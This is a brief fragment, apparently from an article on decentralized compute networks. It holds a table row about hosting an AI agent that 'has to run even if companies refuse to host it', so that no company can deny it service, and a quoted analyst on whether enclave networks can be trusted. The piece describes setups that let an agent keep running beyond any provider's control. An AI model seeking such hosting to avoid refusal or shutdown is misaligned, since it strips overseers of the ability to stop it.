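| Modest sums, for an agent that has to run even if companies refuse to host it | An open network with large groups and limits on how many machines one party can run | No company or landlord can refuse the agent service |

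The last row lists "modest sums" because it costs little to pose as anonymous operators or to open their machines. When someone asked the Ritual analyst whether an open network of enclaves could be trusted with a billion dollars, he answered, "No, but I believe we can get there."
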